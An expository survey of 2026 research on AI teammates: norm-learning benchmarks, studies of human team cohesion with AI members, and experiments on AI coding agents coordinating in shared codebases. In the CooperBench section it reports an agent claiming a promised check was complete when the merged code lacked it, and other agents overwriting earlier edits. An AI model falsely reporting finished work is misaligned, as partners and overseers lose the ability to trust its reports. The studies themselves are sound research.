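*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rules they could not have known beforehand. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten characters in total go about their business. Everyone is subject to a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to use or how to queue, and a red X appears on any character who breaks it. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. It loses points for violations.

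Claude Opus 5 completed the tasks without a violation in 55.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its result rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out what the rule was. People can solve the tasks, and the best human attempts averaged 88%. But this average overstates how well a typical person does, because it counts only the best of about four attempts at each rule.

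The models' understanding improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. Other characters made 173 moves that contradicted this without penalty, but the model revised this inference only when it received a red X itself. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

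Limited memory can't fully explain this failure. Apart from a running record of violations, the model was given only the previous ten steps, so it could have lost track of older moves. But the 173 moves happened over 56 steps, about three per step, so around 30 counterexamples would have been in its input at any one time.

A second experiment, in Wynn, Satija and colleagues' *Reading the Room* (2026), tested memory more directly. A newcomer answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by reading other agents' reasoning. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise, they replied "No response." Even with a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer mostly failed to follow the rule, including when it ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. It did much better when the researchers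 added a component that directed it to look for a rule in the record and bring its messages into line with the group's.

A hint can have the same effect. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave eight models 38 invented group chats, 22 of them from workplaces. In each chat, the members followed an unwritten rule, such as naming a risk before agreeing to a plan, two or three times. The model then had to write the next message with the whole conversation in front of it, so it didn't lack information or need to remember anything.

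| Model | Followed the rule, no hint | Told that a local norm might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Average of all eight models | 33.2% | 46.1% |

The scores without a hint are low partly because the researchers removed chats where a standard assistant's reply would have followed the rule anyway. The improvement for Gemini and Fable is more informative, because the hint didn't name the rule. These two models could work it out, but usually didn't try until they were told there might be one. The hint didn't help most of the other models much, and one did worse with it. Language models in the tests of initiative had a similar weakness, in that they had trouble noticing a teammate's need but nearly always acted on it once they had noticed.

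The unfinished poster looks like a failure of this kind. Just before Team Agent posted the link, the owner had told colleagues they couldn't wait to show them the poster, which implied that the colleagues hadn't seen it and that the owner wanted to choose when they would. The old notes are a different case, because teams often don't record that a document is out of date. The private conversations are different too, because the developers had withheld that information on purpose.

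Telling an agent to look for rules could also make it see rules that don't exist. Wynn and colleagues gave some agents personal quirks that the group didn't require, and the systems that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks. They kept copying even when it had a downside. With replies limited to 200 words, some copied an agent that began its answers with a sonnet, which left little room for their own answers. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when it has a downside. Schein's conformist accepts all of a group's norms, but these systems also adopted habits that weren't norms.

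Li and colleagues found less of this when they gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had already mastered. The model still scored 100% on six and never mistook the habit for the rule. It may be a more selective model, but it also had clearer evidence, because a red X shows exactly who did something wrong and when, while "no response" shows only that something was wrong.

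Real teams rarely give feedback as clear as a red X. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested models' responses to more natural disapproval in simulated chats, where other members objected when a model broke a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its style in 84.3% of the chats where members objected to its behaviour, compared with 57.6% for the weakest of the six models. Across all the models, the rate was 80.4% after a direct reproach and 61.4% after mockery. These figures may overstate how much the models learned, because an apology counted even if the model later broke the norm again.

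Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke the norm less often later in a chat if they had seen more examples of it before their first mistake. The other four models showed no such pattern. Habits from training also made some norms harder to follow. All six models were much better at following a norm of informal address than one of formal address.

Colleagues who want an AI teammate to learn their rules may therefore have to correct it more bluntly than they would correct a person. The colleague who told Noor that Elena gets a lot of email could expect Noor to take the hint. The team could also put its rules in a context file, which an agent reads for project rules and background before it works, but only if the team knows what its rules are.

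## What happens between the human members when an AI joins?

Noor learned when to copy Elena on a bug report because she trusted Jonas enough to ask him. Suppose she and Jonas had chatted for a few minutes before meetings during her first week. Jonas mentioned that he used to run releases, so Noor knew whom to ask about them. He also laughed about once sending a bug report to the whole company by mistake, so she could expect him not to mock her question. These chats weren't about the task they were working on, but they later let her ask Jonas instead of guessing.

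Social talk helps people learn who knows what, which builds a transactive memory. It also contributes to psychological safety, which Amy Edmondson described in 1999 as a shared belief that members can take social risks in the group, such as admitting a mistake. Volunteering information to a colleague is a small social risk, since the colleague may find it obvious or wrong.

People also need to see others take up what they say. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that psychological safety builds up gradually, as members repeatedly find that the group welcomes their contributions. Hierarchies of who speaks form much faster and then reinforce themselves. A newcomer whose first two suggestions get no response may keep the third to herself, even if the team needs it.

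*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) notes that people who work together have to build rapport, support each other and repair conflicts, and that working with an AI partner doesn't require this. That could reduce a team's communication overhead. But if an AI replaces one member of a team of three, the two remaining people still have to maintain their relationship, and they now share the conversation with an AI that doesn't need a relationship with them.

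### Two students, an AI and a stranded climber

Nia Nixon and six colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, studied human-AI teams in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Small teams of undergraduates discussed by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit with a storm approaching. They had about 18 minutes to reach a decision and justify it. Midway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and not registered a route.

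Seventeen teams had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI that played a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr". (The study gives 80 participants, though complete teams would add up to 83.)

The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis, which compares the meaning of each message with that of earlier ones. A program turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages about similar things get similar lists, and then calculates how close the lists are. A person's responsivity is roughly the average similarity between their messages and what the others have recently written. Their social impact is how closely the others' later messages relate to their own.

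Suppose Ana writes that a helicopter can't fly in this wind. Ben's reply should score fairly high if he says that rescuers on foot would need six hours, and low if he says that he has to leave early. "Good point" would probably score low too, because it has almost no content to compare. The method therefore detects whether people develop one another's ideas but largely misses backchannels.

| Average per student | Three students | Two students and an AI |
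|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Social impact | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

Responsivity was about a third lower in the teams with an AI. Students in those teams contributed about as much new information per message as other students, but built less on what others wrote. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging, measured by how valued, accepted and connected they felt, though this difference was right at the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. They felt that team members shared influence less equally, and that difference was statistically significant.

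The AI was the most talkative member in all 16 teams, although its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The more of the conversation it took up, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52). With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to very strong. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI wrote, so they can't show that its talkativeness made the students feel less valued.

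Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, argues that the experiment shows the effect of one particular agent. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and was limited to 50 tokens, or about 40 words, per message. The objection is fair, but an earlier study by the group that ran the experiment (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent running on GPT-4 also came to dominate the team's thinking, so the problem isn't confined to small models. Graffius adds that only three of the students with an AI teammate were men, so the results for those teams come almost entirely from women.

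A more basic problem is that the AI teams had one fewer human, so each student had only one human teammate, instead of two, who could take up her ideas and make her feel accepted. Pairs of students working without an AI might also have reported less belonging than teams of three, but the experiment included no such pairs.

SmarterArticles gives a reason to think that the AI crowded people out, but its strength depends on how the study measured participation. Each student participated less in teams of two students and an AI than in teams of three students, although one would expect each person to talk more when there are fewer people. Group Communication Analysis normally measures participation against an equal share of the messages. Three students always average a third each, but if an AI writes half the messages, the two students average a quarter each, however much they type. If the study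 used this measure, the lower figure results from the AI's share of the messages and doesn't show that the students wrote less than they would have without it.

Whatever caused the students' lower responsivity, it is relevant to a manager who is thinking of replacing a person with an AI, because the new team will also have one human fewer. But the experiment doesn't show that the existing members would respond to each other less if a team added an AI and kept everyone.

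Other comparisons show similar differences. In the virtual-reality task, Qin and colleagues found that people spoke less often and more briefly when one of the pilots was an AI. *Coordinating Minds* compared undergraduates randomly assigned to teams with or without an AI, and the all-human teams reported learning more from one another and considering ideas more inclusively.

In the rescue experiment, the gap between the two kinds of team did not detectably grow during the chat, and the researchers call the disadvantage "immediate rather than emergent". An eighteen-minute chat is too short to show whether people later adjust to an AI teammate.

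### An agent that students found unhelpful

In *Out of sync*, Nixon and colleagues studied teams over a longer period. They followed 17 student teams, with data from 48 students, who met in a chat for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. Every team had an agent called Alex Ivy, which the researchers limited to roughly 30% of the messages so that it would not dominate the conversation. In nine teams, the agent challenged quick agreement with what-if questions. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out when the group had overlooked someone's idea, but it was not allowed to propose solutions.

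Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the students who worked with it came to think better of their own teams. Their ratings of how well members combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements began below those of the other teams and ended above them (p = .015). Positive words also became more frequent in their spoken reflections.

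The agent may have worked as intended, with quiet members slowly learning that the group wanted to hear from them. Or the students may have bonded over their irritation with it. Teams that found the agent less helpful improved more (r = .64), which fits the second explanation. But the supportive agent was also the one rated low, and 17 teams are too few to separate the effect of its behaviour from the effect of people's annoyance with it.

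The study had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether either agent helped or harmed. People often work together better once they know each other, so teams without an agent might have improved more than any in the study. The researchers also changed both versions of the agent after the first session, excluded one session because of a technical fault, and noticed the crossover in the same data they used to test it. They therefore describe their tests as robustness checks, not confirmation.

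The students' replies to the agent contained less agreement and less social language than their replies to people. If an agent takes up more of the conversation and draws more of the replies, total social talk will fall unless people make up for it by talking more socially with each other.

Students also rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. In the rescue experiment, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but if both patterns hold in the same team, a developer who adjusts an agent to get better ratings will make it more talkative, and its human teammates will feel less valued.

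An AI's manner can affect a group even when nobody knows it is an AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes groups of three that included undisclosed AI personas. Contrarian personas lowered psychological safety, while supportive ones improved the quality of the discussion.

### Taking up the AI's words

An AI can also change how people talk to each other after they have stopped using it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had 97 people answer customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT wrote warmly for some participants and formally for others. Each person then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

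Anyone who talks about complaints will use words such as "response" and "please", so the researchers had to separate the AI's influence from the task's. They counted how many words each remark shared with the speaker's own ChatGPT conversations, and how many it shared with the words shown to someone who had used the other version. The average was 3.00 words for the speaker's own conversations and 2.79 for the other person's (p = .019).

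People picked up the AI's wording, but only slightly. The paper describes the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, but the averages differ by 0.21 words, or one extra word in about five remarks. There is also little evidence that the AI changed what people thought. When they wrote down which strategies a customer service team should adopt, the two groups' answers didn't reliably differ, although the researchers say this test could easily have missed an effect.

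In the second experiment, twenty teams of three or four people had 40 minutes on a video call to work out the rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every five to seven minutes, they heard a clue from an "AI" assistant, which was really a set of recordings in either a human or a robotic voice. Half the teams heard useless or misleading clues.

The teams generally didn't trust the assistant, and 77% of participants did not consider it a member. But after it named one of the main parts of the puzzle, the share of mentions of that part that used its term rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when its voice was human and its clues were useful. Teams with useless clues adopted its terms for minor parts but not for the main ones. Distrust seems to have kept people from adopting the assistant's terms only for the parts they were paying attention to.

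Words borrowed from the assistant can help a team coordinate. The puzzle's symbols had no standard names, so a team has to describe a symbol every time it comes up unless its members share a name for it. Once they all call it "the octopus", one word is enough to direct their attention to it. The teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, which focuses people on the same part of the problem at the same time.

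The same process can narrow a team's thinking. The useful clue was that the octopus rule concerned the spacing between the gems, while the misleading clue was that it concerned their size. If everyone starts comparing sizes, nobody checks the spacing.

The narrowing can be hard to notice. Suppose three engineers separately ask the same model why a website went down, and all three come to the meeting talking about "a caching issue". They understand each other at once. They all got the conclusion from one source, but it looks as if they reached it independently, and their agreement may discourage them from checking it.

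Riedl and colleagues mention the risk of narrowing in discussing their results, but neither experiment measured how varied people's ideas were. They also accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably influence people's vocabulary in a similar way. But someone can read and edit a sheet before the team sees it, which isn't practical for everything a language model may write.

The useless assistant's effect on cohesion, which the researchers estimated partly from pronouns, depended on its voice. Teams that heard useless clues in a robotic voice seemed the most cohesive, while teams that heard them in a human voice rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people united against the assistant as an outsider, which was easier when it sounded robotic. Students in the five-week study may have bonded over an irritating agent in a similar way. But each combination of voice and clues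 had only five teams, so one or two talkative teams could have produced the pattern.

### Better work and better moods at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a large field experiment published in *Organization Science* in 2026, gives a more favourable picture. It analyses 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 of whom provided complete survey data. In a one-day online workshop in 2024, they worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to develop ideas that their own business units needed. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the solutions without knowing how people had worked.

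The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. All figures are in standard deviations, and those for emotions are the changes people reported from before the task to after it.

| How people worked | Quality of solution | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not reliable) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
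| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

People working alone with AI matched pairs working without it, and reported at least as large a rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement. For a single day's work, the AI supplied much of what a colleague would have contributed. It also gave people ideas from outside their own field. Without AI, research staff working alone proposed more technical solutions than commercial staff, but this difference disappeared with AI.

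Comparing pairs with and without AI, which the rescue experiment did not do, is a better way to study what happens between people because the number of humans stays the same. Pairs with AI reported feeling better, and their solutions were not reliably better or worse (p = .24). Their solutions were also spread more evenly between technical and commercial, while pairs without AI tended towards one end or the other, as if one partner had prevailed. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which AI agents made discussion more balanced among sports fans predicting baseball games.

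The agents in the baseball study were reactive, and the Procter & Gamble tool responded to prompts, whereas Clever Lamarr took part as a talkative member of the team. That may explain why only Clever Lamarr crowded people out.

The balanced solutions may have come from the AI's text rather than from two colleagues listening to each other, since the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of them. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that human teammates bring friction and dissent, while AI tends to affirm. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

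Both members of a Procter & Gamble pair had the AI's help. When only one person has it, the other may resent it. Welsch and Villa had people play economic games in which only some players had AI assistance. Players without it saw the assisted players as less warm and more competitive, but overall cooperation didn't change significantly.

Because the company's staff were assigned at random, the workshop is good evidence of how AI affects a day's output and mood, but much weaker evidence of how it affects relationships. The survey measured excitement and frustration, and a person can leave a workshop excited about a new tool without learning anything about their partner. Most of the partners barely knew each other beforehand, so the AI had little relationship to strengthen or weaken. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cautions that the emotions were immediate reactions and may not reflect what develops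 in long-term teams.

Suppose Priya, a researcher, spends a day writing a proposal with Tom from the commercial side. They argue about packaging, and she learns that he knows which shops will refuse a refill pouch. When a launch runs into trouble with a retailer five months later, she calls him. If she had worked with an AI instead, her proposal might have been just as good, but she wouldn't know to call Tom. The same could happen to a junior employee who takes questions to an AI instead of a colleague. Two people who have worked together for years already know when to call each other, so they might lose much less.

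## What is missing when people write software with AI agents?

A large program is usually the work of many people over many years. The code shows what they did but seldom why, so programmers often need to know whom to ask.

Suppose Sam works on an online shop and finds a two-second pause in the code that sends payments to a bank. It slows down every order and looks pointless. The code's history shows Rosa added it three years ago, and Sam knows she still looks after payments. She is busy with a release this afternoon, so he asks her the next morning. Rosa says the bank rejects payments that arrive too quickly. Sam leaves the pause alone and adds a comment to explain it, because his team expects comments on odd-looking code.

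Nobody had written down who owned that code, why the pause was there, when it was all right to interrupt Rosa, or how the team expected people to treat odd-looking code. An AI coding agent, which can edit files and run programs by itself, could have deleted the pause in a minute. The change would have passed the team's automatic tests if those tests use a simulated bank that accepts everything.

Developers also avoid interfering with each other's work without asking anyone. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer might do this by working out a colleague's goals from the colleague's recent changes.

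### Slower with AI in 2025, probably faster in 2026

The best-known trial of AI coding tools tested people who already had this kind of knowledge. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. All worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One participant worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript (domenic.me).

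The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that the developers relied on undocumented knowledge of their repository (the project's store of code and its history) that the AI tools lacked. We would expect this if projects are full of pauses like Rosa's. But the evidence for this factor came largely from what developers said, often in response to probing questions that may have influenced their answers. The trial also didn't vary how well the projects were documented, so nobody can tell how much of the 19% came from missing knowledge. And it compared working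 with an AI tool to working without one, rather than to working with a colleague.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Both of its results are uncertain. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time (range 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower).

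METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most will underestimate the gain.

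Surveys give higher figures. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. For March 2025, during the period when the first trial measured a slowdown, they estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. METR also has doubts about the size of the estimates. Its own staff, who knew how far participants' beliefs had differed from the measurements in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates.

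### Changes that pass the tests and fail the review

An agent's code can pass the tests and still be unwelcome. In open-source projects, a developer usually submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three well-known Python projects review 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which changes were written by AI, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

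Some of these changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which has little to do with unwritten rules. Others worked, but the code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later Anthropic models, what went wrong mostly changed. At first fewer changes failed tests, and then code quality improved. This is some reason to expect further improvement, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025.

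The comparison with people is also less harsh than it looks, because the human changes had already been through review and could be revised in response to comments, while the agents had one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and a context file might supply some of them. The 68% also means that maintainers would have refused about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. If the standard depends on who does the review, a newcomer can't learn a single standard.

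*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail? (2026)* sorted 600 rejected pull requests from AI agents by the reason for rejection. In 17%, the change failed the project's automatic builds or tests. In 4%, the maintainers didn't want the feature. In 2%, the change contained only setup or configuration work. Maintainers often answered these with remarks such as "it doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". Other pull requests duplicated work that someone had already submitted. A developer who followed the project would probably have known about the earlier submission, or asked before starting.

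Missing local knowledge can even cause tests to fail. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) concludes that agents often have too little knowledge of how a project writes, sets up and runs its tests. It attributes 23 rejections to much simpler failures, in which the agent crashed, produced wrong output or hit a usage limit.

Maintainers often reject changes without saying why. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), they gave no explanation for 38.8% of the rejected changes. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours working out why 326 fixes were not merged, or about 18 minutes per fix. As with Elena's silence after Noor's first bug report, the sender of a closed request learns that something was wrong but not what. A human newcomer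 could ask someone like Jonas, but an agent that submits a change and moves on to the next project learns nothing from the refusal.

Maintainers reject some changes for reasons unrelated to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes that maintainers had marked as careless AI output. The maintainers closed most of these changes without comment or review, and sometimes the only reason they gave was that the change looked AI-generated. Rejection rates therefore partly reflect maintainers' patience with AI, so METR's blind review is better evidence of the changes' quality.

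### Two agents, one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination directly, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that a single programmer could add together but that usually affect the same lines of code. In one task, both features are new kinds of check that have to go on the same list of things the library offers.

Two agents each receive one feature to build and their own copy of the code. Neither can see the other's feature or copy, but they can message each other at any time. When they finish, a program merges their work and resolves trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

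Pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of tasks, while a single agent succeeded in 48%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded in 26% and a single agent in 47%. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. More agents probably also meant more features that had to work. But if that were the only cause, one would expect success rates of about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so something else was also going wrong.

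Messages between the agents hardly helped. The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, and their changes did conflict less. With GPT-5, the share of tasks that succeeded after an ordinary merge rose from 13.9% without messages to 20.4% with them. But after the merging program had resolved the conflicts it could, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could fix afterwards.

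Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 26% of the failures to poor communication. In one run, an agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no answer. Both agents continued with assumptions that might have been incompatible.

In 32% of the failures, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else, and later reported that the work was complete, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't look at the other agent's copy of the code to verify it.

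Wrong expectations about the partner caused the remaining 42%. In one case, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would put that function. The first agent had the information it needed but went on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints a similar exchange. One agent warned its partner that adding a block of code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete block, including the first agent's part, and did so. The fluent reply obscured the fact that the warning had changed nothing, as when the Gemini models acknowledged a correction without revising their work.

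Successful pairs were much more exact. One agent listed the lines it would edit, and its partner agreed to leave them alone and start at the line below. In the task with the two checks, an agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work, and its partner picked one. These agents succeeded with explicit coordination, which was essentially the only kind the experiment allowed. They couldn't look at each other's unfinished code, as people on a software team usually can. Scrub nurses were also worse at anticipating the surgeon when a robotic system separated them.

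No humans took part in this experiment. Khatua and colleagues theorise that working with people and working with other agents depend on the same abilities, but they didn't test this. A person might notice an unanswered question and ask again, or might believe a false "complete" just as the other agent did. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two leading models.

### Do newer agents work together better?

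In a later version of the study, from October 2026, Khatua and colleagues added human pairs and report that these pairs solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents. So splitting the work doesn't make the tasks unreasonably hard. Lack of programming skill doesn't explain the agents' results either, because the best models failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. We still don't know how well a person and an agent would do as a pair.

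The project has also rerun the benchmark with GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model. In *docs*, the contributor ProKil (2026) reports results for 50 of the tasks, and CooperBench (2026) reports them for nearly the full set.

| Model and tasks | One agent | Two agents, messages only | Two agents who can share code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all tasks | 48% | 28% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | 48% | 26% | 56% |
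| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 56% | not tested | 51% |

With messages alone, pairs of the newer model did no better than pairs of the old one. When they could also fetch each other's code, their success rate on the 50 tasks doubled from 26%. Small differences in the table mean little, since another run of 50 tasks gave 54% for one agent and 50% for pairs with shared code. But the doubling is too large for that kind of variation to explain.

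Sharing code caused a new problem. In 32% of all pairs, the two agents ended up with identical code, which often meant that both had adopted one feature and lost the other. The best success rates, 61% or 62%, came from teams in which one agent led and combined the work, with a shared task list and a shared folder. Removing the folder cut the number of successes in 50 tasks from 31 to 15, while removing the formal system for requests and replies raised it to 35. Access to a partner's actual work seems to have helped more than better rules for communicating about it.

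Mediratta and colleagues built a harder test in November 2026. It simulates two developers who each give an agent a request without knowing about the other's request. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants the option of sorting it in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and each version works alone, but the code can't keep both. A programmer who knew about both requests could write one line that satisfies them. In other tasks, the two changes merge without conflict but don't work together, as when one agent's function returns a list and the other agent's code needs a dictionary.

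The table gives success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| How the agents worked | Requests that clash | Pieces that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with each given the other's request | 56% | 83% |
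| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

Letting the agents exchange messages made little difference, but giving each agent its partner's request almost closed the gap. Opus could combine the two jobs when it was given both and told to solve them together. It was much worse at finding out what its partner was doing and acting on that in time. The agents' messages were mostly about the right parts of the code, but agents often read them too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

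Letting the agents take turns also worked well, because the second could build on what the first had written. This is practical for two agents but not for a company with thousands of developers. The second agent overwrote its predecessor's edits in 30% of handovers when it could see the edit history, compared with 15% when it saw only the current code. Agents that saw the history often took the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as intentional. Sam, by contrast, saw Rosa's name beside the pause and took it as a reason to ask her.

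This test also had no human participants, but it shows a loss that affects people. Two developers who both had to edit the sorting line would probably have noticed each other's work. If each gives the job to an agent, they may not discover the conflict until somebody tries to merge the results.

### What colleagues learn from each other

Programmers teach each other a lot while they work. In pair programming, two developers share one computer and talk about the code as they write it. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared pair programming with AI-assisted programming in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*. They gave 19 developers the same task. Some worked in human pairs, and others worked alone with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on an early OpenAI model.

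The researchers divided each session into episodes, which start when someone asks for knowledge or offers it. Suppose Sam asks Rosa how to connect to the bank's system. While she explains, an error appears because a piece of software is missing, and they spend a minute installing it before she goes on. Dealing with the error is a second episode inside the first. An episode can end in understanding, as when Sam repeats the explanation in his own words, or in trust, as when he says "fine with me" and relies on Rosa's expertise. The two may also give up, get sidetracked or decide that the question doesn't matter.

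Successful episodes were about as frequent with Copilot as in human pairs. Copilot also gave useful reminders, such as suggesting a forgotten command to save changes to a database. Human pairs had more exchanges, but some were distracting. The main difference was that developers accepted Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny. Counting successes can hide this, because a developer who simply trusts an answer still gets one that works. Sam could finish the task without understanding the answer, but he would need to understand it when the bank changes its rules.

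Nineteen developers are too few to show that the two settings are equally good for learning, and current agents write far more of the code than Copilot did then. The comparison also leaves out what the other partner gains. If Sam explains to a human colleague why the shop handles refunds by hand, the colleague can tell the next person who asks. Sam may learn just as much when he works with Copilot, but nobody else on the team learns from him that way.

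Human pairing also has drawbacks. Welter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which pairs worked faster and produced better software but used more total working hours, and experienced programmers benefited less. They also cite a study in which students were more motivated and less anxious with an AI partner but felt the strongest sense of collaboration with a human one.

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of its staff. Many said Claude, the company's AI model, had become the first place they went with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some saw fewer chances for mentoring as a result. One senior engineer was sad that junior engineers came with questions less often, but thought the junior engineers got better answers and learned faster. These are the impressions of people at the company that sells Claude, so they may not be typical.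 They also don't show whether the junior engineers ended up knowing less about the code or about one another.

### Do the gains outweigh this?

For many tasks, asking an agent is probably a good substitute for asking a colleague. Sam gets an answer at once, and he can repeat a question without annoying or interrupting anyone. If he wants to know how to sort a list, asking Rosa would waste time for both of them. But only Rosa knows why there is a pause in the payment code. An agent could still give Sam a plausible explanation, and he might not realise that he needed to ask anyone else.

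Measures of output also leave out some of what teams lose. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found gains of 14% to 51%, but those studies counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, which can all rise when an AI writes longer code or splits a job into smaller pieces. METR's trials avoid that problem by timing tasks that the developers had defined beforehand, but they count only the developer's time, not the reviewer's. Saving 18% on a two-hour task frees about 22 minutes. If the reviewer then needs an extra half hour to find out why a pause has disappeared, the team has lost time on a task that the trial would record as faster.

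Rosa also loses information when Sam doesn't ask her. She would have learned from his question that someone was about to change the payment code, and perhaps that her pause needed a comment. A trial that times individual tasks can't measure this loss, because the trouble may start months later, when Rosa changes the code herself or leaves the company.

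## What is missing when people write text with AI?

Sam's team can at least run its payment code and see whether it fails. A report has no automated tests, so people who write one together depend even more on knowing what the others meant.

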